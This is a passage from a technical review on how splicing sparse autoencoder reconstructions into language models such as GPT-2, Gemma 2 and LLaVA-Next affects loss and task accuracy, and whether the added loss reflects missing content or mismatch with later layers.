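In a further test, the damage varied considerably between tokens. Gurnee took single tokens at position 48 in their passages and, for each one, compared the KL divergence caused by the SAE's reconstruction with that caused by 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more. When a commenter proposed a general explanation for the gap, Gurnee objected that it implied unusually high damage on every token, which the plot didn't show. The plot also conflicts with a literal version of the even-spread view, in which every prediction is harmed nearly equally.

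Gurnee then looked for a pattern in the worst cases. The gap between SAE and random errors grew somewhat with the size of the error and varied with position. It correlated most strongly with the gap at other layers, which suggests that some tokens are persistently hard for SAEs to represent. But the twenty tokens with the largest average gap at layer 6 had no obvious theme, and the gap varied a good deal between occurrences of the same token. Gurnee took this to mean that the failures depend on context. The worst tokens looked rare, but across the whole vocabulary, a token's frequency had about zero correlation with its gap.

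Another researcher, in an informal forum comment about one layer of GPT-2 small, recalled that most datapoints had a similar loss after splicing, but a very long tail of datapoints did much worse. This needn't contradict Gurnee, because the increase in loss can have a long tail even if the SAE does more damage than a random perturbation almost everywhere.

The experiment used GPT-2 small, so it can't show whether a splice would remove advanced skills that this model never had. The passages were also short and, going by the experiment's description, ordinary text.

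### Rare tokens

The most easily tested version of the concentration view predicts more harm on rare tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined this prediction for reconstruction error, using Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, as Gurnee had. They gave the model single tokens preceded only by the start-of-text marker. At layers 5, 8 and 11, reconstruction error was smaller for tokens that were more common in web text.

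Dooms and Wilhelm trace this to an imbalance in the training data. Some short sequences of tokens occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length, so they dominate the average error that an SAE's training reduces. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of the features in these SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

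Frequency had a weaker effect for pairs of tokens than for single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that this is because a rare pair often consists of two common tokens, whose features the SAE already has. Almost every token in ordinary text has others before it, so if one preceding token is enough to weaken the effect, the error on a rare word in the middle of a paragraph may depend much more on the paragraph than on how rare the word is.

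This would fit Gurnee's finding of no correlation with frequency, but the two experiments measured different things. Gurnee compared the SAE with random vectors at the same distance, which removes much of the effect of error size. Rare tokens could have larger errors, so that splicing raises their loss more, even if the ratio of SAE damage to random damage is the same for rare and common tokens. Neither experiment measured the rise in loss on rare tokens in real text, which is what the rare-token version of the concentration view is about.

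Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy provides some indirect evidence about the loss. They gave the SAE a lookup table with one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction, so it can use its features for the context. In Pythia-1.4B, splicing in an ordinary SAE at layer 12 raised the loss by 7.6%, while one with a lookup table raised it by 4.5%. At layer 20 the figures were 15.5% and 12.1%. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might narrow with more training.

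Part of the loss added by splicing in the SAE therefore came from a failure to represent tokens and their contexts at the same time, which a simple table could fix. But the improvement is again an average, so it could come from rare tokens, which now have their own vectors, or from all tokens, if the SAE uses its freed features to represent context better.

### Position in the text

A token's position affects reconstruction more clearly than it affects the loss. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that their activations contain more features because more text precedes them. Lieberum and colleagues found something similar in longer passages of 1,024 tokens. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error rose steeply over the first few tokens and then levelled off gradually. For attention layers, which gather information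 from earlier in the text, it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. For MLP layers, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly, possibly because much of what they compute involves short phrases that need little context.

If this error translated directly into loss, the spliced model would make its worst predictions late in a passage, where it has the most context to use. That would give the concentration view some support, because following a long argument or a complicated instruction depends on such context. But Lieberum and colleagues also measured the added loss by position, and the results were too noisy to show much beyond slightly less added loss for the first few tokens. If the splice added nearly the same loss to every token, averaging over a couple of thousand passages would give a smooth curve. The noise therefore means that the changes on single tokens are large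 compared with their average, though either a few severe failures or a widespread mix of harm and improvement could produce it.

These experiments used text of moderate length, and an SAE can fail much more badly on passages longer than those it was trained on.

Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, activations at the first position of a passage are more than ten times as long as those elsewhere. The SAE reconstructed these activations unusually well relative to their length, but splicing in the reconstructions raised the loss more at this position than at others.

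The explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on information from earlier positions. An attention head must always put its attention somewhere, and when nothing in the text is relevant to it, it can attend to a token with an abnormally large activation. The large component of that activation matters to later tokens, but Gao and colleagues suspect that it does little for the prediction made at the first position itself. Suppose this component has a length of 3,000 and the rest of the activation, which does matter for that prediction, has a length of 100. If the SAE loses half of the squared length of the rest, its error is only 0.06% of the total squared length, so the reconstruction looks nearly perfect.

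The two measures also rank layers differently. In GPT-2 small, the relative reconstruction error was lower in the last two layers than in earlier ones, but splicing there increased the loss more.

Delisle and Tan measured how much a few of these abnormal tokens contribute to reconstruction error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1.9% of tokens had abnormally large activations. Outside the single direction that dominates the variance, their average squared error was 18 times that of ordinary tokens, which implies that they accounted for about a quarter of the remaining error. In GPT-2, the SAE reconstructed the abnormal tokens better than ordinary ones, so although they made up 1.4% of tokens, they accounted for less than 1% of the corresponding error. The concentration of error can therefore differ greatly between models, and GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer ones.

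Delisle and Tan then trained SAEs on activations without the dominant direction and added the exact value of that component back at the end. This lowered the splice cost from 0.115 to 0.065 nats in Qwen, but only from 0.081 to 0.074 nats in GPT-2. In Qwen, two-thirds of the reduction in reconstruction error came from the abnormal tokens, so a small minority of tokens may have caused much of its splice cost. If so, that part of the cost came from a quirk in how the model stores its activations and need not have involved any rare knowledge or difficult reasoning.

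The loss also doesn't have to rise on the tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly, because later positions draw on earlier ones and an error at one token can spoil predictions further on. Gurnee tested this by replacing only the activation at token 32 and tracking the predictions for the next 16 tokens. The damage was smaller than when every activation was replaced, but the SAE's errors still did more harm than random ones at the later positions. Finding which predictions get worse therefore requires measuring the change in loss at each token, not just the reconstruction error.

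### Kinds of text

Lieberum and colleagues also compared how much splicing raised the loss across parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text from different sources. Because this comparison measures loss, it bears more directly on the question than the reconstruction results do. Of the sources they tested, splicing raised the loss least on DeepMind mathematics, a set of generated mathematics problems, and most on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages.

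The Europarl result supports the rare-token version of the concentration view. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the SAEs do badly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. The model had learned more about other languages than the SAEs captured, and an average over English text would barely show the shortfall. The cause here seems to be the mix of training data, so a more varied mix might remove much of the disparity.

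Lieberum and colleagues point out that the mathematics text is especially formulaic, so the result on it is only weak evidence against the fear that splicing damages hard reasoning most. Much of a generated problem follows a template, and a model can predict the template without being able to find the answer. Suppose the answer makes up 5% of the tokens, and splicing adds 1 nat of loss to each of those and nothing to the rest. The average loss then rises by only 0.05 nats, although each token of the answer has lost almost two-thirds of its probability. Splitting the text by source can miss this damage, because the tokens that depend on reasoning are a minority within the source.

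Both results also concern only the added loss, so they can't show that the harm to Europarl is disproportionate to its share of the recovered loss.

### Breakdowns that are still missing

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 split the splice cost by token frequency, by the original model's confidence or by subject. Delisle and Tan, for instance, give only average splice costs for nine models, between 0.08 and 0.24 nats. *Breaking the Block* (2025), which describes a way of training SAEs for chat models that keeps the training text continuous, is a partial exception. It reports the KL divergence for special tokens, such as the markers that structure a conversation, separately from the figure for the whole vocabulary. In one comparison on the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the overall KL divergence fell from about 0.002 with conventional training to about 0.000002. Special tokens are worth separating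 because they are few and a chat model relies on them to tell an instruction from an answer. But they are not rare in conversations, and separating them from other tokens does not measure the loss on obscure facts.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) gives a finer breakdown of tokens, though for a different purpose. It compares models that differ only in the random seed used in training. It sorts tokens by frequency, part of speech and the probability a trained model assigns them, and lists the tokens on which the models' predictions differ least and most. The same method would work for comparing an original model with its spliced version. Differences between seeds would also provide the noise baseline that Gurnee wanted. If the predictions of two equally good models differ on a token as much as those of the original and spliced models do,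 the SAE may not have lost anything important there.

Sorting tokens by the original model's confidence introduces a statistical bias. The loss on a token that the original model gave 99% probability can fall by at most 0.01 nats but can rise without limit, while the loss on a token it gave 0.1% can fall by as much as 6.9 nats. Splicing would therefore seem to harm confident predictions and help unconfident ones even if it only added random noise. Researchers can avoid much of this bias by sorting tokens according to the confidence of a separate model, such as one trained from another seed.

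Testing for disproportionate harm also requires each token's loss in the ablated run. Suppose that ten tokens in a thousand are rare, that splicing adds 1 nat to the loss on each of these and 0.04 nats on each of the others, and that ablation adds 10 nats on every token. The rare tokens then account for 20% of the added loss but only 0.9% of the recovered loss, which is the kind of imbalance that the concentration view predicts. The spliced model would still have a loss-recovered score of 99.5%. The three runs used to compute that score are enough for this calculation, provided the loss on each token is recorded.

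## Which tasks fail in the spliced model

Loss on individual tokens shows where the spliced model's predictions get worse, but not whether it can still answer a question or finish a calculation. Researchers have to run the model on tasks to find out, and the results can look much worse than the average loss suggests, or somewhat better.

### How accuracy departs from average loss

Many benchmarks score one answer per question. That answer often depends on a single token, so even a large rise in that token's loss hardly affects the average loss across all tokens.

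Accuracy also depends on whether the model ranks the right answer first. Suppose the original model gives the right option a probability of 40% and the best wrong one 38%, and splicing changes these to 37% and 41%. The model now answers wrongly, although the loss on the right option has risen by only 0.08 nats. If the right option instead falls from 90% to 55%, the loss rises by 0.49 nats but the answer stays the same. The drop in accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many questions the original model got right by a narrow margin. Changes can also cancel out in the net score. If splicing makes ten right answers wrong and corrects five wrong ones on a hundred questions, the score falls by only five points, although fifteen answers have changed.

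A small increase in loss per step can greatly reduce a model's chance of completing a long answer. If an answer needs n steps and the model can't recover from a mistake, adding s nats to the loss on each step divides the chance of success by e^(ns). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 200 steps about 82% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds about 13% of the time. The loss has risen by only 0.009 nats per step, which on a ten-nat scale would still count as 99.9% recovered. These success rates are lower limits for a model that can notice and correct its errors.

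Errors compound more when a model writes its own answer than when it only scores given answers. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies how to compress a passage into learned vectors from which a language model can regenerate it. When the model generates text by choosing the most probable token at each step, a small early error can make the rest diverge from the original. Errors don't build up this way on the multiple-choice benchmarks HellaSwag (everyday situations) and ARC (school science), where the model only compares given continuations. Imperfect regeneration hardly affected SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on them. The experiment didn't involve SAEs, but the same reasoning applies to splicing, so a good multiple-choice score may be weak evidence that a spliced model can write out a long solution.

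### Word prediction in GPT-2 small

In 2024, two researchers tested GPT-2 small on two reading benchmarks, using the same public SAEs that Gurnee used. Those SAEs were trained on 128-token passages of web text. The researchers spliced in one layer's SAE at a time and tested the model on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a short passage. In the Children's Book Test, it reads 20 sentences from a story and has to supply a noun missing from the next one.

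Without splicing, the model answered 26.6% of the LAMBADA questions correctly. Splicing at early layers did little harm, while splicing at late layers lowered accuracy noticeably. On the Children's Book Test, splicing at early layers did more harm, lowering accuracy from 41.9% to about 0%. Splicing at late layers preserved about two-thirds of the original accuracy.

The length of the text probably explains most of this difference. The researchers ran the model on 1,024-token passages of web text, and the SAEs behaved as they had in training up to about the 128th token. After that, the reconstruction error, the number of active features and the loss added by splicing rose steeply, especially at early layers. The last layer's SAE did not degrade until about the 200th token. Twenty sentences of a story run past 128 tokens, unlike most LAMBADA passages.

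Difficulty doesn't explain the collapse well, because GPT-2 small had originally answered more of the story questions than of the LAMBADA ones. A loss-recovered score measured on 128-token passages would not have revealed the collapse. A reader suggested that the SAEs couldn't represent the model's signal for a token's position, and one of the researchers agreed that this probably explained most of the failure at the first layer. But that signal is a small part of the activations at later layers, so it seemed unlikely to explain the large errors there.

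The researchers then looked at which LAMBADA questions had changed. They sorted the questions into four groups: those both versions of the model got right, those both got wrong, those only the original got right and those only the spliced model got right. The rise in loss and the reconstruction error were each distributed in roughly the same way in all four groups. Both were averaged over the whole passage, in which the answer is only one word. The change in the right answer's log probability did differ between the groups, but it didn't always predict whether the model's answer became right or wrong. On some questions the spliced model became correct although the right answer had become less probable, because the answers previously ranked above it fell further. Similarly, splicing at layer 11 led to about the same loss as splicing at layer 10, but lower accuracy.

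The average loss on a passage barely predicted which questions would change. That doesn't by itself support the concentration view. Splicing at different layers did not consistently hurt the same questions, and the researchers described the effect on the right answer as quasi-random. If splicing had deleted a fact needed to answer a question, the harm to that question would probably have appeared at several layers. But SAEs for different layers may lack different features, so the result is only mild evidence that the harm was more like noise than missing knowledge.

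### Captions and exam questions

A newer experiment shows a larger failure alongside a high loss-recovered score. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-Next 7B, a language model that also takes in images as a series of image tokens. They trained SAEs for five of its middle layers on 1.2 million captioned images. On held-out captioned images, the SAEs recovered about as much loss against zero ablation as SAEs for text-only models do.

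The researchers then tested the spliced model on three benchmarks of questions about images, MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. Accuracy fell slightly when they spliced in reconstructions at the image tokens only, but when they did so at all tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model failed to give coherent responses.

Rajaram and colleagues think this is probably because the SAEs learned mostly from captions and simple instructions, while the benchmarks consist of complex multiple-choice questions. This is plausible and would also explain why the loss-recovered score didn't reveal the problem, since they measured it on captions too. The SAEs were also very sparse, averaging about five active features per token, which may have been enough for captions but not for multiple-choice questions.

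The small drop at image tokens may not mean that the SAE captured the image information well. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the activations at all image tokens with zeros, and after layer 12 this had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. They concluded that the model had by then moved what it needed from the image into the text tokens. Splicing at the image tokens of a later layer might therefore do little harm even if the SAE had captured almost nothing. The near-chance result also doesn't show that splicing removed the ability to reason about images in particular, because a model that can't write a coherent response will fail easy and hard questions alike.

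In both experiments, the tasks that collapsed differed from the SAE's training text, in length for GPT-2 and in format for LLaVA-Next. The failure matters to anyone relying on the SAE whatever its cause, but the cause affects what it implies about the unrecovered loss. If the mismatch caused the collapse, SAEs trained on longer passages or on exam questions should restore much of the accuracy, and measuring the loss on such text would have revealed the problem. If the tasks failed because they are hard, accuracy should stay low even with suitable training text. Neither group trained a second set of SAEs to test this, so the two collapses are good evidence that a high score doesn't transfer to unfamiliar text, but weak evidence that hard reasoning depends on the last few percent.

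### Exam scores beside the loss

A fairer comparison would use tasks that have a similar format but make different demands. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) comes close to this for three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The paper fine-tunes the model around the SAE to reduce the loss that splicing adds, but it also reports scores for the spliced models before fine-tuning. MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, the common-sense test, both give four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The table shows accuracy and the calculated share of the original model's margin over guessing that splicing removed.

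| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | Margin lost | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, spliced | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 21% | 55.0% | 50.9% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 13% | 61.2% | 58.3% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 3% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 11% |

Chen and colleagues report the corresponding losses less precisely. Across the Gemma SAEs they used, the repair removed 30% to 55% of the loss added by splicing and left 0.01 to 0.17 nats, so the added loss before repair can't have been much more than 0.4 nats. On a ten-nat scale, that is at least 96% recovered. Delisle and Tan, who trained their own SAEs for the two smaller models, found that splicing added 0.089 and 0.080 nats, or about 99% recovered. If the SAEs behind the table were of similar quality, a shortfall of one to four percentage points in loss recovered coincided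 with a drop of up to a fifth in the model's margin over guessing.

These losses of ability are real, but they aren't consistently larger on the more demanding task. The two smaller models lost more of their margin on exam questions than on common sense, while the largest lost more on common sense. Chen and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Most of those scores fell, by up to five points, and a couple rose slightly. With standard errors of about 1.5 points, these changes don't show much of a pattern either.

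The scores also allow a rough version of Shlegeris's proposed test, which measures how much of a strong model's lead over a weaker one survives. The original 9B model leads the 2B model by 20.7 points on MMLU and 6.2 points on HellaSwag. Splicing removed 28% of the first lead and 47% of the second. On Delisle and Tan's text, the 9B model's loss was 0.223 nats lower than the 2B model's, and splicing in their SAE removed 36% of that difference. If the SAEs that Chen and colleagues used increased the loss by a similar amount, splicing removed about the same share of the 9B model's lead on the tasks as on the loss. This roughly fits the even-spread view, since the spliced model performs like an ordinary model somewhat smaller than the original. The calculation combines results from different SAEs, so it can rule out only a large difference between those shares on these two tasks.

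The spliced 27B model did worse by this test. It scored no better on HellaSwag than the original 9B model, so it lost its entire 4.1-point lead. On MMLU it kept a little under half of its 2.1-point lead, but this share is very uncertain because each score has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points. The small percentage lost on MMLU in the table can give too favourable an impression, because the 9B model already has most of the ability that puts the 27B model above guessing.

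Chen and colleagues report only the overall MMLU score, which could still hide a collapse in a few subjects. When Bushnaq argued for measuring splices in training compute, a reader asked whether anyone had looked at the drop on MMLU by category. The reply was that there was some work like this, but much less than the topic deserved, and that researchers who train SAEs should also talk to the degraded model to see how it has become worse.

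In a breakdown by subject, a score on 100 questions would have a standard error of up to five points, about as large as the drops in the table, so several subjects would appear to collapse or improve by chance. Researchers can reduce this noise by comparing the two models question by question and pooling the subjects into two groups, those that mostly require recall and those that require calculation. A much larger loss in the calculation group would support the reasoning version of the concentration view. A mismatch in format would be unlikely to explain that difference, because all the questions have the same format.

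Such tests are lacking partly because researchers have had a different goal. Karvonen and colleagues note that most new SAE designs have aimed at better reconstruction for a given number of active features. Designers trying to lower the average error have no particular reason to find out which exam questions the remaining error affects.

### Long chains of reasoning

Small errors should do the most damage when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, which multiple-choice tests don't cover. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what an MLP computes from its input instead of reconstructing activations. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason at length. In the reasoning model, they replaced each of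 the 28 MLPs with the corresponding base-model MLP plus a transcoder that approximated what fine-tuning had changed. The transcoders were very sparse, with between 0.1 and 10 active features per token and layer.

They measured how closely each version matched the reasoning model on 5 million tokens the reasoning model had written. The error rate below is the share of positions where the altered model's most probable token differs from the reasoning model's.

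| Version | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs (hybrid) | 28.5% |
| Hybrid plus the sparsest transcoders | 13.6% |
| Hybrid plus the densest transcoders | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned directly, without sparsity | 8.5% |

With the transcoders, the model wrote answers as long as the original's, from about 4,000 tokens on the problem set MATH500 to about 13,000 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. On these and two other benchmarks, it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added.

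This result shows how much the simple compounding calculation can exaggerate the effect of token-level errors. With an error rate of 9.2%, the altered model's top token would differ from the original's at around 370 places in a 4,000-token answer. If each difference were fatal, the altered model would never solve a problem. But many of the differences are presumably between equally good wordings, and a reasoning model can also check its work and correct mistakes. The calculation is better suited to tasks where every step has exactly one right outcome and nothing gets checked, such as copying a long string of digits.

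Hu and colleagues also have a reason to think that sparsity didn't cause the remaining shortfall in accuracy. When they fine-tuned the MLPs directly, without forcing the model to use only a few features, it fell short by a comparable amount. They suggest the training data was the cause, since they used 50,000 reasoning transcripts from one model, whereas DeepSeek had used 800,000 from another. In this model, the computation that the sparse explanation missed doesn't seem to have been especially important for reasoning.

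The hybrid without transcoders supports the opposite worry. It agreed with the reasoning model on 71.5% of tokens, but even the base model agreed on 60.8%, and the hybrid showed little sign of reasoning. Its answers were only slightly longer than the base model's, and its accuracy rose moderately on some of the mathematics benchmarks. Its average agreement was fairly high even though it mostly lacked the reasoning model's distinctive ability, which is the problem Shlegeris and Greenblatt feared with the loss.

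The transcoders' success doesn't carry over directly to ordinary SAEs, because the transcoders modeled only the changes made by fine-tuning and left the base model's MLPs running in full. Hu and colleagues also trained them on reasoning transcripts, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, so the mismatch that may have caused the failures in GPT-2 and LLaVA-Next was much smaller. The experiment does show that a sparse replacement in every layer doesn't necessarily destroy long reasoning.

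Splicing ordinary SAEs into several layers at once has gone much worse. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using publicly released SAEs. Before any repair, the model's loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs, almost 10 with five, and 7.83 with seven. The loss with five is worse than it would be if the model predicted each token from overall word frequencies. A reasoning benchmark can't show which abilities depend on the missing content when the model is this damaged.

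*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 selected MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 with transcoders and compared the resulting images with the original model's on 512 prompts. The model generates each image in four steps, so errors could build up across both layers and steps. The altered model kept the composition, the placement of objects and the general style, while the differences were concentrated in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This resembles the concentration view. Losing such details hardly matters for many pictures, but a language model that gets a sign wrong in a proof has failed the task even if it keeps the outline.

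### Whether sparsity favours cues over reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the pressure to use few features leads an SAE to keep simple signs of reasoning, such as the word "wait", and to discard more complex variation that accompanies them. If they are right, fixing the mismatch in training text would not fully solve the problem.

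Their argument starts from a simplified model of an activation vector on reasoning text:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a cue that appears in many reasoning traces, and a is its strength. The vector g is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. It stands for everything that varies between traces. The SAE describes h with a list of feature strengths z, chosen to minimise

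‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here W is the dictionary, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature strengths and λ sets the penalty for using them. If the dictionary's directions are at right angles, the optimal SAE reduces the size of each component of h by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

A single strong component survives this treatment, while a large number of weak ones do not. Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so that the cutoff is 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8. If g is spread over 100 directions, its typical component is only 0.1, and the SAE drops nearly all of them. The theorem of Ma and colleagues puts an upper limit on how much of the squared length of b·g survives on average:

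b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

In the example, u is 2, so at most about 5% survives, even though the cue and the varying part started with equal squared lengths. With 400 directions, the limit is below 0.01%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty.

The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary, whose directions span exactly the space that reasoning uses. This strengthens the result in one respect, because missing features can't explain the loss. The theorem also assumes that the varying part is Gaussian, so every trace uses all the directions a little, which is about the worst case for any sparse method. If each trace instead used a few of the directions strongly, perhaps one for each kind of logical step, those components would exceed the cutoff and the SAE would keep them. The main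 question is which of these patterns real reasoning follows, and the theorem assumes the first. Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as motivational, and it covers how an idealised SAE encodes an activation, not how a real one learns its dictionary.

It is also unclear whether the discarded part is reasoning. They describe it as including differences in phrasing and rhetorical structure between traces with the same meaning. An SAE that lost these might have a large reconstruction error and still preserve what the later layers need to reach the right answer.

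They tested individual features in six models. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that most clearly distinguished reasoning text from ordinary text, then inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that involved no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded. For 248 of the features that did not, a language model wrote counterexamples: ordinary passages that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that should not. By this test, none of the 248 tracked reasoning itself.

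This is a good reason to distrust a label such as "reasoning feature", but it doesn't show how well a spliced model would reason. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant information could be distributed over many features, in which case a splice might preserve it even though no single feature passed their tests. They also cut their texts into pieces of 64 tokens, too short to contain much of an extended argument. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, could remove features and measure the effect on accuracy. In their study, 2.4% of the transcoder features produced the hesitation words typical of reasoning models. Removing these features shortened the answers by more than half but didn't lower accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. The features were therefore mostly unnecessary for solving the problems, though the transcoders as a whole preserved much of the ability to solve them.

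## Whether the gap is missing content or damage done by splicing

A spliced model may predict worse even if the SAE's reconstruction contains the same information as the original vector. The later layers learned to work with the vectors that the earlier layers produce, and a reconstruction can be unlike any of those. If this mismatch causes most of the increase in loss, the SAE misses less of the model's capability than the size of the unrecovered loss suggests.

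In the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Nanda called this "clumsiness in our ablations" and gave several ways it could happen. Models rescale each activation vector before passing it to a layer, so replacing one component with its average can change the scale of all the others. One attention head may also cancel part of another's output, so replacing the first head leaves that part in place. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the substitution and thought the error could mean that the explanation was wrong in some important way.

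Shlegeris is right that a perfect reconstruction would do no harm, since the later layers are affected only by differences between the reconstruction and the original. But the difference may be trivial. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the reconstructions of the Gemma Scope SAEs are about 10% shorter than the true activations. Loss caused by this shortening alone doesn't mean that any content is missing.

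Greenblatt suggested a way to tell the two causes apart, which is to retrain the rest of the model, or to learn a linear correction on top of the explanation. The idea can be written as a sum. Let L₀ be the original loss, L₁ the spliced loss, and L* the lowest loss that the later layers could reach if researchers retrained them to work from the reconstructions:

splice cost = (L* − L₀) + (L₁ − L*)

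The first bracket is the cost of missing content, because no retraining can recover information that the reconstructions lack. The second is the cost of mismatch. If the loss is 2.00 nats originally, 2.10 after splicing and 2.04 after the best possible retraining (L*), then 40% of the splice cost comes from missing content and 60% from mismatch. Nobody can find L* exactly, but the improvement from even partial retraining gives a lower bound on the mismatch cost. The main complication is that retrained layers may also learn to recompute something that the SAE dropped.

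### Retraining the model around the SAE

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one Greenblatt had proposed. They froze the SAE and the model's weights, and added a small trainable correction to the weight matrices in the later layers. Each matrix W became W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices whose product has a rank between 1 and 256. They trained A and B on 15 million tokens to bring the spliced model's predictions as close as possible to the original model's.

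With the Gemma Scope SAEs, the corrections removed 30% to 55% of the loss that splicing added. They all came after the SAE, so they couldn't change its input and had only its reconstructions to work with. At least about a third of the added loss in these models therefore seems to have come from mismatch rather than missing content. The true share may be higher, because the corrections were still improving when training stopped and higher-rank ones did better.

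It is harder to say whether this correction repairs the original computation or replaces it with another. Chen and colleagues compared activations in the later layers with those of the unspliced model over 500,000 tokens. The correction brought them slightly closer, which favours repair. Correcting only the first layer after the SAE also achieved 88% of the improvement from correcting all the later layers, which suggests that the correction is a fairly simple adjustment to the incoming vectors. Some relearning is still possible, but 15 million tokens is very little text for relearning rare facts, given that Google trained even the smallest of these models on about 2 trillion.

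The improvement was widespread. Most of it came from tokens whose loss fell by between 0.01 and 1 nat, and the loss rose on 37% of tokens. The mismatch therefore looks much as we would expect on the even-spread view. We can't conclude the same about the loss added by splicing that remained after the corrections. If the corrections removed mostly widespread damage, the remainder could be more concentrated than the original added loss.

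The same corrections recovered a similar share of the accuracy that splicing had cost on exam questions and common sense.

| Model | MMLU, corrected | Share of drop recovered | HellaSwag, corrected | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.8% | 31% | 52.1% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.7% | 26% | 59.6% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 71.3% | 33% | 62.7% | 40% |

Each score has a standard error of 0.4 or 0.5 points, so the individual shares are rough. Across the three models combined, the correction recovered 29% of the drop on MMLU and 37% on HellaSwag, a difference well within the noise. If splicing had lowered exam scores mainly by disrupting the later layers, a correction that removed a third or more of the loss added by splicing should have raised those scores more. Most of the drop remained, which fits missing content, although longer training might have reduced it further.

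The result is very different when several SAEs are spliced in. With five SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the corrections lowered the loss from 9.88 nats to 2.94. The model's original loss was probably a little below 2.25 nats, the corrected loss with a single SAE. The corrections therefore removed about 90% of the loss added by splicing, so nearly all the damage from stacking SAEs was evidently avoidable.

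However, some of these corrections came before an SAE as well as after one. The model could therefore learn to express information in a form that the next dictionary could represent, which would compensate for features missing from that dictionary. A low loss would then show that the altered model works well with these dictionaries, but not that they contain the features the original model used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes. One such purpose is auditing what a deployed model can do.

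### What the reconstruction error consists of

Gurnee found that SAE errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, but random errors are perhaps too easy a comparison for this to support the mismatch explanation. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, in which the excess harm disappeared when the comparison errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. Models seem to be sensitive to the directions in which their activations actually vary. An SAE that omits or confuses real content would make errors in those directions, so it could cause this harm without producing vectors unlike the model's real activations.

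Engels and colleagues split the error into two parts. They took about 247,000 activations from text in the Pile, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. They then looked for the matrix B that best predicts the SAE's error from the activation x:

x − SAE(x) ≈ Bx

The product Bx is the linear part of the error, and the rest is the nonlinear part. A feature missing from the dictionary should mostly show up in the linear part, because if the feature always adds some amount of a fixed direction to the activation, a matrix can read off that amount and reproduce it. When the SAE activates the wrong feature, or misses one that falls just below its threshold, the error depends on whether a cutoff was crossed, so a matrix can't reproduce it.

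The linear part made up 15% to 72% of the error's variance, and its share was smaller for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features. In the middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, and only the linear part shrank. This would be expected if a larger dictionary adds missing features without making the SAE better at choosing among them.

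Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part reduced the loss added by splicing roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have reduced it by slightly more than its share. In an SAE with about 16,000 features, the two parts were about equally large, so each would account for around half of the added loss. This gives the concentration view little support. If missing features were much more important than their size suggests, restoring the linear part should have removed clearly more than its share of the added loss. But the measure was again an average over tokens, so a few very important features could have gone unnoticed.

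Engels and colleagues propose that the linear part contains more than missing features. In their account, an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which could be noise or structure that doesn't consist of separate features, and much of this dense component ends up in the linear part. They tested this on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions. Noise added to the activations showed up mainly in the estimate of the dense component, and noise added to the SAE's output showed up mainly in the nonlinear part. The method didn't work as expected on activations built from random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling the ones made from reconstructions.

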